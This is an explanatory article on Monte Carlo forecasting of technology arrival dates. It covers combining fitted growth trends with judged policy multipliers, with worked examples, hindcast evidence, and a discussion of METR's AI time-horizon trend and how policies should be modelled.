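# Monte Carlo Forecasts of Technology Timelines with Subjective Policy Multipliers

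## How the method turns a trend and a judgement into a range of dates

A technology timeline forecast estimates when a technology will reach a stated level of performance, cost or use. Many forecasters start with a measured quantity that has grown at a fairly steady rate, extend that growth into the future, and note the year in which the quantity crosses a threshold. Government policy can disrupt the trend. A subsidy may speed it up, and an export control or licensing rule may slow it down, but there are often too few comparable laws to measure by how much. Some forecasters therefore scale the trend by a factor they choose themselves to represent policy. Because they are unsure of both the trend and the factor, they have a computer draw a random value for each, calculate the arrival date, and repeat this thousands of times. They often publish the resulting range of dates as a "confidence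 interval".

### A trend and a factor

A trend model uses past data to estimate how fast a measured quantity grows and when it will reach a threshold. Moore's law, a familiar example, takes the historical rate of improvement in computer processing as a guide to future performance. According to the National Academies' survey chapter *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, all such models assume that the future is a logical extension of the past, and extrapolation gets harder when the forces behind the past data change substantially. A major new law can be such a change.

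A policy multiplier is a number that scales the speed of the trend to represent the effect of policy, such as laws, subsidies or export controls. A multiplier of 1 leaves the trend unchanged, 0.5 halves its speed, and 1.2 makes it 20% faster.

An invented case with easy numbers makes the arithmetic visible. Some quantity has to double 5 times, a 32-fold increase, before the technology counts as having arrived. Write g for the speed of the trend in doublings per year and m for the policy multiplier. The arrival time, in years from now, is

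T = 5 / (g × m)

At one doubling a year, the wait is 5 years if policy has no effect and 6.25 years if policy cuts the speed of growth to 0.8 of its original value. Because the formula divides by m, each further cut of 0.1 in m adds more time than the last. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 adds about 0.9 years, while going from 0.6 to 0.5 adds about 1.7. The formula also assumes that policy acts on the speed of growth, and with the same strength throughout, which is one of several possible modelling choices.

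### From single numbers to distributions

Nobody knows g or m exactly, so the forecaster gives each a probability distribution instead of a single value. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2008), a guide to Monte Carlo methods for measurement scientists, defines a probability distribution as a function that gives the probability that a variable takes any given value or falls within any given set of values. A percentile is a point on the distribution with a stated share of the probability below it. Five percent lies below the 5th percentile, and half lies below the 50th, which is the median. The middle 90% lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

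In the example, g has a median of 1 doubling a year and a 90% range of 0.80 to 1.25. The multiplier m has a median of 0.8 and a 90% range of 0.5 to 1.28. Both are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). A lognormal variable is always positive, which suits a speed, and its range is set by a ratio. The range for g runs from the median divided by 1.25 to the median multiplied by 1.25, and for m the ratio is 1.6. The example gives about a 22% chance that m is above 1, which would mean that policy on balance speeds the technology up.

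The distribution for g comes from past data and the error in fitting them, while the distribution for m comes from somebody's judgement. In measurement science, a Type A uncertainty comes from observed frequencies, and a Type B uncertainty comes from an assumed distribution that expresses a degree of belief. OIML takes these terms from an older guide and treats both types as legitimate uses of probability. But once both distributions are in the model, the later steps don't distinguish the one based on data from the one based on judgement.

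### The algorithm

Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) describes Monte Carlo simulation as choosing random values for the independent variables, running the equations to get a single result, and repeating this with new random values, perhaps thousands of times, to get a range of results.

1. Fit the trend model to past data. This gives a central value for g and a spread for its error.
2. Choose a distribution for the multiplier m: its shape, its median and its spread.
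3. Draw one value of g and one value of m at random. For a lognormal m, the computer draws a number z from the standard bell curve and sets m = 0.8 × exp(0.286 × z), where 0.286 is the standard deviation of the logarithm of m.
4. Compute T = 5 / (g × m). This completes one run.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 10,000, and keep every value of T.
6. Sort the values and read off the percentiles. With 10,000 runs, the 500th value marks the 5th percentile and the 9,500th marks the 95th.

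Five runs might look like this (the draws are made up for illustration):

| Run | g | m | T in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 3.6 |

The simulation interval is the range that holds the middle 90% of the simulated dates. With the trend alone (m fixed at 1), the median is 5 years and the interval runs from 4.0 to 6.25 years. Adding the multiplier, which is a judgement, raises the median to 6.25 years and makes the interval three times as wide, from 3.7 to 10.5 years. This interval extends about 2.5 years below the median and 4.3 years above it. Such asymmetry is normal for lognormal inputs, and it raises the average arrival time to about 6.6 years.

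More than one interval can hold 90% of the probability. OIML distinguishes the interval that leaves equal probability in each tail from the shortest interval that holds the same probability. The percentiles in step 6 give the equal-tailed interval. In the example, the shortest 90% interval runs from 3.3 to 9.8 years.

### Checking the answer without a computer

The example is simple enough to solve exactly. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction:

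ln T = ln 5 − ln g − ln m

The number 5 is fixed. When g and m are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the other, the variance of ln T is the variance of ln g plus the variance of ln m. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation. It adds even though the formula subtracts, because an error in either input spreads the result.) In a bell curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, which gives

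- standard deviation of ln g = ln(1.25) / 1.645 = 0.136, with variance 0.0184
- standard deviation of ln m = ln(1.6) / 1.645 = 0.286, with variance 0.0816
- variance of ln T = 0.0184 + 0.0816 = 0.100, with standard deviation 0.316

The 90% range for T then runs from the median divided by 1.68 to the median multiplied by 1.68, where 1.68 is exp(1.645 × 0.316). With a median of 6.25, the range is 3.7 to 10.5. If a program runs the six steps 10,000 times and gives results far from these figures, it has a bug.

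Combining the slow ends of both ranges, 0.80 and 0.5, gives 12.5 years, and combining the fast ends, 1.25 and 1.28, gives 3.1 years. The resulting range is too wide for independent inputs, because a slow trend and a harsh policy seldom occur in the same run. It would be the correct 90% range only if g and m always rose and fell together.

Most published models cannot be reduced to one line of algebra. If a trend accelerates or a policy starts partway through, simulation is the practical way to get the percentiles, but the answer is still fixed. OIML notes, for measurement, that the model and its input distributions completely specify the output distribution, and that no random physical process is being simulated. More runs bring the computed percentiles closer to that fixed answer without adding information about technology or policy, all of which went in at steps 1 and 2.

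### From a card game to trend impact analysis

Forecasters have made random draws from numbers set by judgement since the 1960s. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the cross-impact method in 1966, when they asked whether a forecast could be based on people's perceptions of how future events interact. Gordon recounts that they first applied it in *Future*, a game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described a future event and gave its probability, which Gordon and Helmer had set largely by their own judgement. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. For instance, event 12 might become 10 percent more probable and event 53 might become 15 percent less probable. Players could also "invest" in an event they wanted, which was the game's version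 of policy.

In 1968 Gordon and Hayward programmed the cross-impact procedure at the University of California, Los Angeles. The computer went through the events in random order, decided whether each one happened and adjusted the probabilities of the rest. It repeated this many times and counted how often each event occurred. Gordon's 1994 version of the method expresses a cross impact as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. In one example, the occurrence of one event raises the odds of another from 0.33 to 1.50, and this factor of 4.5 is in effect a judged multiplier. To test a policy, the analyst changes the affected probabilities, runs the matrix again and compares the results. In a chemical industry example, setting the probability of greater government intervention in innovation to 100% raises the chance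 of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 29%.

Cross-impact analysis can reveal some mistakes in expert judgement, because the probabilities an expert gives can contradict one another. If one event has a probability of 50% and a second has 60%, then the probability of the first given the second must lie between 0.17 and 0.83, so an expert who answers "zero" has got at least one of the three probabilities wrong. A lone policy multiplier, such as 0.8, can't be checked this way, because any positive number is compatible with the trend. However, cross-impact analysis relies on the assumption that in some applications people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones, which Gordon called "unproved".

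Trend impact analysis, which Gordon proposed in the late 1970s, comes closer to today's timeline forecasts. It extrapolates a trend and adjusts the result for events that experts think possible. Alikhani, Hosseini Golkar and colleagues (2025), in *Study Protocol for Applying Trend Impact Analysis in Health Futures Studies*, call the unadjusted extrapolation "surprise-free". They ask experts how probable each event is, how strongly it would affect the trend, and when the effect would begin, peak and settle. In their worked example, the baseline is 1,500 new HIV cases in Iran in 2030, and an effective vaccine, which would cut cases by 70%, has a 50% chance of arriving. Multiplying the three numbers takes 525 cases off the baseline (the protocol prints 535) and leaves 975. That figure is the average of two possible outcomes, 450 cases with the vaccine and 1,500 without it. A Monte Carlo version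 would put about half its runs at each outcome, so the reader would see how far apart they are.

Taghizadeh, Alesaeidi and colleagues (2023), in *Trend Impact Analysis (TIA) of community-based futures study for pediatric obesity*, ran a Monte Carlo version, also for Iran. They fitted a straight line to six yearly figures between 2008 and 2018 for the share of children and adolescents who were overweight or obese. Extended to 2031, the line reached 29.10%. A panel of experts, 14 in the first round and nine in the second, judged the probability and strength of seven new influences, including a tax on unhealthy food and compulsory annual body measurements for students. The researchers simulated the summed effects 10,000 times and added the median and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to the line. Their forecast for 2031 was 23.07%, with a "confidence interval" of 20.80% to 26.65%.

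The baseline forecast of 29.10% falls outside that interval. As the paper describes the calculation, the fitted line enters as a fixed number, so the interval's width comes entirely from the judged events and doesn't reflect the error from fitting a line to six points. The printed procedure also counts an event as happening when the random number exceeds the event's probability, so an event that the panel thought 80% likely would happen in 20% of the draws. This rule seems to be reversed, and Gordon's instructions use the opposite one. If the researchers' code follows their text, all 10,000 repetitions contain the error.

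### What kind of interval comes out

Strictly, a confidence interval is a claim about repeated sampling. *Prediction interval vs Confidence interval* (2020), a short note that follows the statistician Rob Hyndman, explains that if one could repeat the experiment indefinitely, a 95% confidence interval would contain the true value of the parameter 95% of the time. A forecaster who fits g to data can make such a claim about g if the statistical assumptions hold, but not about m, because there is no experiment to repeat. The 10,000 runs only repeat the arithmetic with the same assumed median and spread.

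Suppose a second forecaster uses the same data, code and median for m but is more confident about policy, and gives m a 90% range of 0.64 to 1.00. That confidence alone narrows the simulation interval to between 4.6 and 8.6 years. Both forecasters can truthfully report the middle 90% of their simulated dates, but under the first forecaster's inputs, the second's interval has only a 68% chance of containing the arrival date.

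The simulated range is still not a confidence interval when only some of the inputs have one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses simulation to study whether AI progress could become self-accelerating, draws six uncertain inputs 200,000 times. One is the growth rate of the length of task that AI systems can complete, and its spread comes from a confidence interval. Four others are spread evenly across ranges, on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. The output mixes these different kinds of spread, and the paper calls the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile a "95% interval" rather than a confidence interval.

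The JCGM, the joint metrology committee behind the guide that OIML republishes, uses the term "coverage interval" for a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, "based on the information available". In its vocabulary, the JCGM says not to call such a range a confidence interval, to avoid confusion with the statistical concept. OIML repeats the instruction and gives "credible interval" and "Bayesian interval" as other names. A simulation interval is a coverage interval in this sense, provided that the input distributions express what the forecaster believes. The term is confusing in forecasting, however, because forecasters use "coverage" to mean the share of past forecasts whose stated range contained what happened.

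"Prediction interval" sounds like a better fit, because it refers to a future value and not to a parameter of a model. It sets a harder standard, though. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error in a forecast from a statistical model:

- random variation in individual outcomes
- error in the estimated parameters
- uncertainty about the model's settings, such as how many past values it uses
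- doubt about whether the model was right for the historical data
- doubt about whether it will go on being right

A confidence interval usually accounts for error in the parameters and takes the rest as given, but a prediction interval should ideally account for all five sources of uncertainty.

The range of 3.7 to 10.5 years leaves out much of the uncertainty on that list. The spread of g covers the error in one estimated parameter. The formula has no term for year-to-year fluctuations in the quantity, and it assumes that growth takes the form of steady doubling and that the threshold is exactly 5 doublings away. The spread of m allows for the trend to change, but only because of policy, and only by as much as the forecaster chose. To justify calling this a 90% range, we would need a record of earlier forecasts made the same way, with about nine in ten of their ranges containing the date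 on which the technology arrived.

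## Fitting the trend and measuring its error

Past data can test the speed g in T = 5 / (g × m), but not the policy multiplier m. A forecaster can fit g to the early part of a record, forecast the later part, and compare the forecasts with what happened. To judge whether the errors are too large, the forecaster needs a trend model that also gives their expected size.

### A random walk with drift

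Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on a log scale, and real data wander around that line. Write y for the natural logarithm of the measured quantity. A random walk with drift is the rule

y next year = y this year + μ + a random shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, so one doubling a year means μ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The shocks average zero and have standard deviation K, the yearly noise. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a lucky year growth continues from the new, higher level. An ordinary regression line treats the scatter around the line as temporary, which makes distant forecasts look more certain than they are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the random walk forecast technology costs more accurately than regression on average, especially at short horizons.

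The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last n yearly changes. If the shocks are independent, that average has an error variance of K²/n. A forecast t years ahead multiplies the error in the speed by t, and so multiplies its variance by t², which gives K²t²/n. Meanwhile t new shocks arrive, each with variance K², and add K²t. The new shocks have nothing to do with the old ones, so the variances add:

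error variance = K² × (t + t²/n)

The t term in the bracket comes from future noise, which more past data cannot reduce. The t²/n term comes from error in the estimated speed. It shrinks as the record gets longer, but it grows faster than the t term as the horizon increases. The two terms are equal when t = n, meaning the forecast horizon is as long as the record.

In the example, let K be 0.17, with ten yearly changes and a five-year horizon. The variance is 0.0289 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.217, and the standard deviation is 0.47. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 0.67 doublings, or 0.67 years at one doubling a year. The 90% range for the arrival date is about 3.9 to 6.1 years. The spread assumed for g gave 4.0 to 6.25 years, so the assumption was about right for this horizon.

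A standard deviation of about 14% for g would not be right for every horizon. The error in the estimated speed is only about 8%, and the extra width stands in for future noise. But a spread in g produces an error proportional to t, while accumulated noise grows more slowly. Two years out, the spread in g gives an error of 0.27 years, compared with 0.38 from the random walk. Ten years out, the errors are 1.36 and 1.10 years, respectively. A simulation that covers both horizons should draw each year's shock separately.

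The forecaster must also estimate K from the same ten changes. Farmer and Lafond allow for the error in that estimate by replacing the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when there are few data points. In the example, this change widens the 90% range from 1.1 to 1.2 years on either side of the median.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical cost records. They collected data on 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. Most of the remaining 53 were chemicals. The others included transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they estimated μ and K from only the latest five yearly changes, then forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.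 They divided each error by the technology's own estimated K to put all the errors on one scale, then pooled them.

The errors grew with the horizon much as t + t²/n predicts, but their mean square was about twice what the formula gave. Farmer and Lafond traced the difference to shocks that were not independent. In their corrected model, each year's change contains a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, so good years tend to follow good years. With a θ of 0.63, equivalent to a correlation of 0.45 between successive changes, the model matched the errors well from three to 20 years ahead, but the actual errors at one and two years were still somewhat larger than predicted.

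The value of 0.63 for θ was chosen because it fitted the forecast errors. Estimating θ from the individual cost records gives an average of about 0.25, but a statistical test rejected that value. So 0.63 may reflect faults in the model, such as ignoring gradual changes in speed, as well as true correlation. It is still the better value to use because it reproduces the errors that forecasters would have made. In the example, it raises the error from 0.67 to 0.87 years. Together with the Student distribution, it widens the 90% range for the trend alone to between 3.4 and 6.6 years.

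Forecast errors fell as the number of yearly changes used to fit the trend rose from four to 16, as expected if each technology keeps improving at roughly the same rate. Over horizons longer than about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

The hindcasts make the method look more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, and a forecaster at the time could not have done so. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A technology that looks promising to a forecaster today may stall, and the pooled errors contain few such cases.

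They also found that faster-improving technologies are noisier. Among the five whose costs fell fastest, K ranged from 0.24 for transistors to 0.83 for DNA sequencing. The example's K of 0.17 is therefore low for something that doubles every year. With the transistor's K and independent shocks, the error would be 0.95 years instead of 0.67.

### Time or production

Many analysts prefer an experience curve to a time trend, because time does not lower costs by itself. In an experience curve, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, an idea that comes from Wright's 1936 study of aircraft. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the two models by running the same kind of hindcast on 51 of the technologies. They gave the experience curve the true figures for future production, which no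 real forecaster has, and it still did only slightly better than the time trend.

The reason is that production of these technologies mostly grew exponentially, and adding it up over the years smooths out the fluctuations. The log of cumulative production therefore rises almost linearly, so using it to predict cost is nearly the same as using the year. For solar modules, the log of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, and the log of cost fell by 0.38 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying the two gives a yearly fall of 0.121 in the log of cost, the same as the time trend fitted directly.

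The two models give different forecasts when something changes the growth of production. If a government cut the growth of solar production by half, the experience curve would predict half the yearly fall in log cost, about 0.06, while the time trend's forecast would not change. A forecaster can therefore use an experience curve to model a policy through its effect on production. But this works only if production causes the cost to fall, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Lower prices also raise sales, which would produce the same correlation. Their data also came from published experience curves, so products that never followed one are probably missing.

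### Curve, threshold and window

The error formula assumes that the trend has the chosen shape. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and found that S-shaped growth curves are still commonly used alongside time-series models. An S-curve looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling. They note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve, but early data help little with that choice.

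Suppose the quantity in the example follows a logistic curve (an S-curve) and is growing today at one doubling a year. If the ceiling is 64 times today's level, the quantity reaches the 32-fold threshold after 5.9 years instead of 5. With a ceiling of 40 times it takes 7.1 years, and with a ceiling of 30 times the technology never arrives. Even the 40-fold ceiling slows today's growth by only 2.5%, which is far too little to detect against yearly noise of 17%, so the forecaster has to get the ceiling from physics, economics or judgement.

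In the example, each extra doubling needed to reach the threshold adds a year to the forecast date. For a vaguely defined technology, the choice of threshold can outweigh everything else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

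The estimated rate of progress depends on which years of data the forecaster uses. The average of n yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by n, because the values in between cancel. An unusual starting year therefore changes the slope of the entire forecast. Farmer and Lafond's results support using long windows, provided that the rate has been stable. If it has changed, old data pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer holds.

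### How METR's trend depends on the starting year

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a trend that many AI forecasts rely on, including AI 2027. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a different doubling time for this horizon for each starting year of the trend. The last column of the table shows when, at each doubling time, the successors of a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

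| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 24 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months |

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. It contains neither of the other two estimates, so the choice of window matters more here than the error within a window. METR calculates the interval by resampling tasks and runs, which shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be selected. A forecaster also needs to account for future noise in the random walk, which the interval doesn't include.

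The trend also depends on which tasks are included. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. Only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, by October 2026 METR's fit for the period since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days, or roughly four months, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Others tend to omit the starting year when they repeat the figure. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the result of METR's original plot, which showed seven months for 2019 to 2025.

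The choice of fitting window can cause large forecast errors. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that started from a horizon of about five hours and applied the long-run rate of slightly under two doublings a year. This implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

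A single model is weak evidence, and the 95% interval for this one ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. The random walk starts from the latest value and treats it as exact, so any error in that measurement shifts the forecast, and the simulation has to add that uncertainty separately.

Errors in the human times shift the level of the whole trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertain human times and for people who failed a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 129 days per doubling, that moves the date when the trend reaches any fixed threshold by about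 five months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

### Breaks and wrong measures

The error formula assumes that μ and K stay constant. But Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts include the breaks that occurred in 53 cost histories, so their corrected formula partly accounts for ordinary breaks. It can't account for a break that has no precedent in those records.

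AI may be going through such a break now, because AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the speed in the example doubled today, the technology would arrive in 2.5 years, well below even the wider range of 3.4 to 6.6 years.

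The same runs can show a break in the trend on one measure and not on another, so a forecaster's growth rate can depend on which measure is used. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models plan experiments on eight research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran them. They measured how much less computing a model needed than the best human expert to reach the same score. Among leading models, this advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). They also measured the model's final score relative to the expert's, regardless of how much computing the model used. This ratio doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

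Equal steps on the measured scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR estimates GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes, so the trend since 2023 includes this easy stretch and may overstate the speed of progress at longer horizons.

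Success on the tasks may also be a poor guide to the technology being forecast. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Gains have been faster in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Even there, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert.

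Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between performance on tests and in real work. At an 80% success rate, horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting scores from a broader index of AI capability. Taken at face value, the gap is a little over five doublings. At METR's current rate, that would delay arrival by nearly two years. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, and the delay would be longer if that continues. In the running example, five more doublings would move the median for the trend alone from 5 years to 10. A forecaster can add the gap to the threshold as another uncertain input, but with figures from only two companies, they would have to choose its spread mostly by judgement.

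## Deciding what the policy multiplier changes

To get an arrival date from a policy multiplier of 0.5, the modeller must specify what it halves. The formula T = 5 / (g × m) applies the multiplier to the speed of growth from today until the technology arrives. But a law could also cause a one-off loss, take effect in two years, or expire before the technology arrives. The table compares these cases, holding the trend at one doubling a year.

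| Effect of the policy | Calculation | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 1 | 5 years |
| Halves the current level | (5 + 1) / 1 | 6 years |
| Halves the speed from today | 5 / 0.5 | 10 years |
| Halves the speed from year 2 | 2 + 3 / 0.5 | 8 years |
| Lengthens the remaining time by half | 5 × 1.5 | 7.5 years |
| Halves the speed for the first two years | 2 + 4 / 1 | 6 years |
| Stops growth for the first two years | 2 + 5 / 1 | 7 years |

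Halving the level delays reaching the threshold by one year, the time needed to regain one doubling, however far away the threshold is. The delay from a slower speed grows with the distance. With 10 doublings to go, halving the speed would delay reaching the threshold by ten years.

A policy multiplier above 1 means delay if it applies to the remaining time, but acceleration if it applies to speed. Multiplying the remaining time by 1.5 is the same as multiplying the speed by 0.67. If an expert gives a multiplier for time and the forecaster enters it as a multiplier for speed, the forecast turns a delay into an acceleration.

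The choice also affects the width of the forecast. In the running example, m has a 90% range of 0.5 to 1.28. If m multiplies the speed, with the trend still fixed, this range puts arrival 3.9 to 10 years away, compared with 4.6 to 6.0 years if m multiplies the level.

### Start dates, expiry and ceilings

Researchers who measure the effects of past policies also have to decide what shape the effect takes. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain how to extend the trend from before a policy and compare it with what happened afterwards. They illustrate six shapes:

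- a change in level
- a change in slope
- a change in both
- a change in slope after a lag
- a temporary change in level
- a temporary change in slope that leaves the level permanently different

They advise choosing the shape in advance, based on what is known about how the policy works, because picking whichever shape fits best makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. Their example is Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. The heart risk from passive smoking fades quickly, so the researchers assumed an immediate change in level and found about 11% fewer hospital admissions for acute coronary events. Lung cancer rates respond much more slowly and variably, so an immediate change would be the wrong shape for them. A future policy has no outcome data yet, so the forecaster has to rely on the mechanism.

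Giving a policy a start date makes the simulation interval lopsided, because the policy can't affect runs in which the technology arrives before that date. Suppose a law halves the speed of progress from year 4. This law would leave the 5th percentile of the trend-only forecast at 4.0 years, but move the median from 5 to 6 and the 95th percentile from 6.25 to 8.5.

Many policies take effect gradually. If the speed falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 doublings a year over the first four years, the technology arrives in year 8, as it would if the speed halved suddenly in year 2. A forecaster can therefore replace a steady phase-in with a sudden start at its midpoint, as long as the technology arrives after the phase-in ends.

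A temporary policy that multiplies the speed by m for D years delays arrival by (1 − m) × D years, provided that it ends before the technology arrives and growth then returns to its old speed. Halving the speed for four years moves arrival from year 5 to year 7, whereas a permanent law would move it to year 10. The GHG Protocol's *Policy and Action Standard*, a rulebook for estimating how policies change greenhouse gas emissions, tells users to assume that other policies in force will continue indefinitely unless they have a stated end date. This is a reasonable convention for accounting, but a forecaster who thinks repeal is likely should treat the policy's duration as a separate uncertain input.

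A ceiling can prevent arrival. If a law caps the quantity at 20 times today's level, growth stops after 4.3 years, short of the 32-fold threshold. If the government lifts the cap in year 8 and growth resumes at its old speed, the technology arrives in year 8.7. If the cap stays, the technology never arrives, and no speed multiplier above zero can reproduce that result. A forecaster who includes a possible ceiling has to report the share of runs with no arrival date. Once that share passes 5%, the 95th percentile has no date.

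### Compared with what?

The fitted speed g already includes the effects of policies that were in force when the data were collected. For example, MIT News reports that, according to Trancik, a researcher who studied why solar power's cost fell, policies that stimulated market growth accounted for about 60% of the decline. A forecaster who fits a trend to solar costs and then adds a multiplier above 1 for "subsidies" counts the past subsidies twice. Continuing them as before corresponds to a multiplier of 1, and only stronger support would justify a higher one. If the 60% applied equally to the yearly fall in log cost, ending all such support would require a multiplier of 0.4.

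A policy often covers only part of the record, and the multiplier for keeping it depends on how much. Suppose a law halves the speed of growth, the ten years of data average one doubling a year, and five doublings remain. If the law was in force for all ten years, the fitted trend already includes its full effect, so the multiplier is 1 and arrival takes 5 years. Applying 0.5 as well would wrongly give 10 years. If the law was in force for only the last two years, the average combines eight years at 1.11 doublings a year with two at 0.56. The multiplier is then 0.56, and arrival takes 9 years.

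The same check applies to export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so a trend fitted to Chinese models released since 2023 already reflects some of the effect. A multiplier below 1 would have to represent tighter controls, or effects that the existing controls have not yet had.

The forecaster should be able to answer the question "compared with what?" for every multiplier in the model. The details depend on what it multiplies:

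- **Level:** compared with the level measured on what date? If the policy had already begun by then, the measurement may include the loss.
- **Speed:** compared with the average speed over which years, and under which policies?
- **Remaining time:** compared with the wait at what speed, counted from when?
- **Temporary change:** compared with what path after the policy ends, the old speed or a faster catch-up?
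- **Ceiling:** compared with what limit if there were no law?

Estimates from policy studies need the same check, because their baselines may differ from a fitted trend. The GHG Protocol defines the baseline as the conditions most likely to occur without the policy being assessed. It includes other policies already in effect, as well as those formally adopted and likely to be implemented. A trend fitted to past data can't contain the effects of implementing a law that is not yet in force. If a study's baseline includes such a law, the forecaster has to add its effect to the trend before applying the study's estimate. The standard also warns about free riders, who receive a subsidy for something they would have done anyway. Counting their actions as an effect of the subsidy would make its multiplier too large.

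### Two policies acting through one channel

Multiplying two factors is correct only if each policy changes the speed by the same proportion whether or not the other is in force. This isn't the case when both policies restrict the same thing. Suppose an export control leaves a developer with enough chips for 0.7 of its old speed, and a limit on electricity lets it run enough chips for 0.8. The developer has too few chips to reach the electricity limit, so the correct factor is 0.7 and arrival takes 7.1 years. Multiplying the factors would give 0.56 and an arrival time of 8.9 years.

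The GHG Protocol gives an example with home insulation. A subsidy alone would lead 20,000 households to install it, and an information campaign alone would lead 10,000. If 5,000 households are in both groups, the two policies together reach 25,000, so adding their separate effects overstates the total. Adding them can also understate it. If the groups don't overlap, but another 20,000 households would act only when they had both the money and the information, the total would be 50,000.

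One remedy for overlap is to estimate a single multiplier for the whole package of policies, although the result won't show the effect of each policy. The Institute for Global Environmental Strategies did something similar when it assessed China's energy efficiency programme for about 1,000 large industrial firms. Three other policies affected the same firms in the same years, so the institute assessed all four together and attributed 58% of the industrial sector's energy savings from 2006 to 2010 to the package. Overlap is a separate problem from correlation between uncertain factors, because multiplying overlapping factors gives the wrong answer even if the forecaster knows both exactly.

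### Policies that act on an input

Many policies change an input to progress, such as computing power or production, and the speed of progress may not change in proportion. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the pace of AI research rises with the square root of the computing power used for it, so quadrupling computing power doubles the pace. On that assumption, halving computing power in the running example would multiply the speed by 0.71, and arrival would take 7.1 years instead of the 10 it would take if speed fell in proportion.

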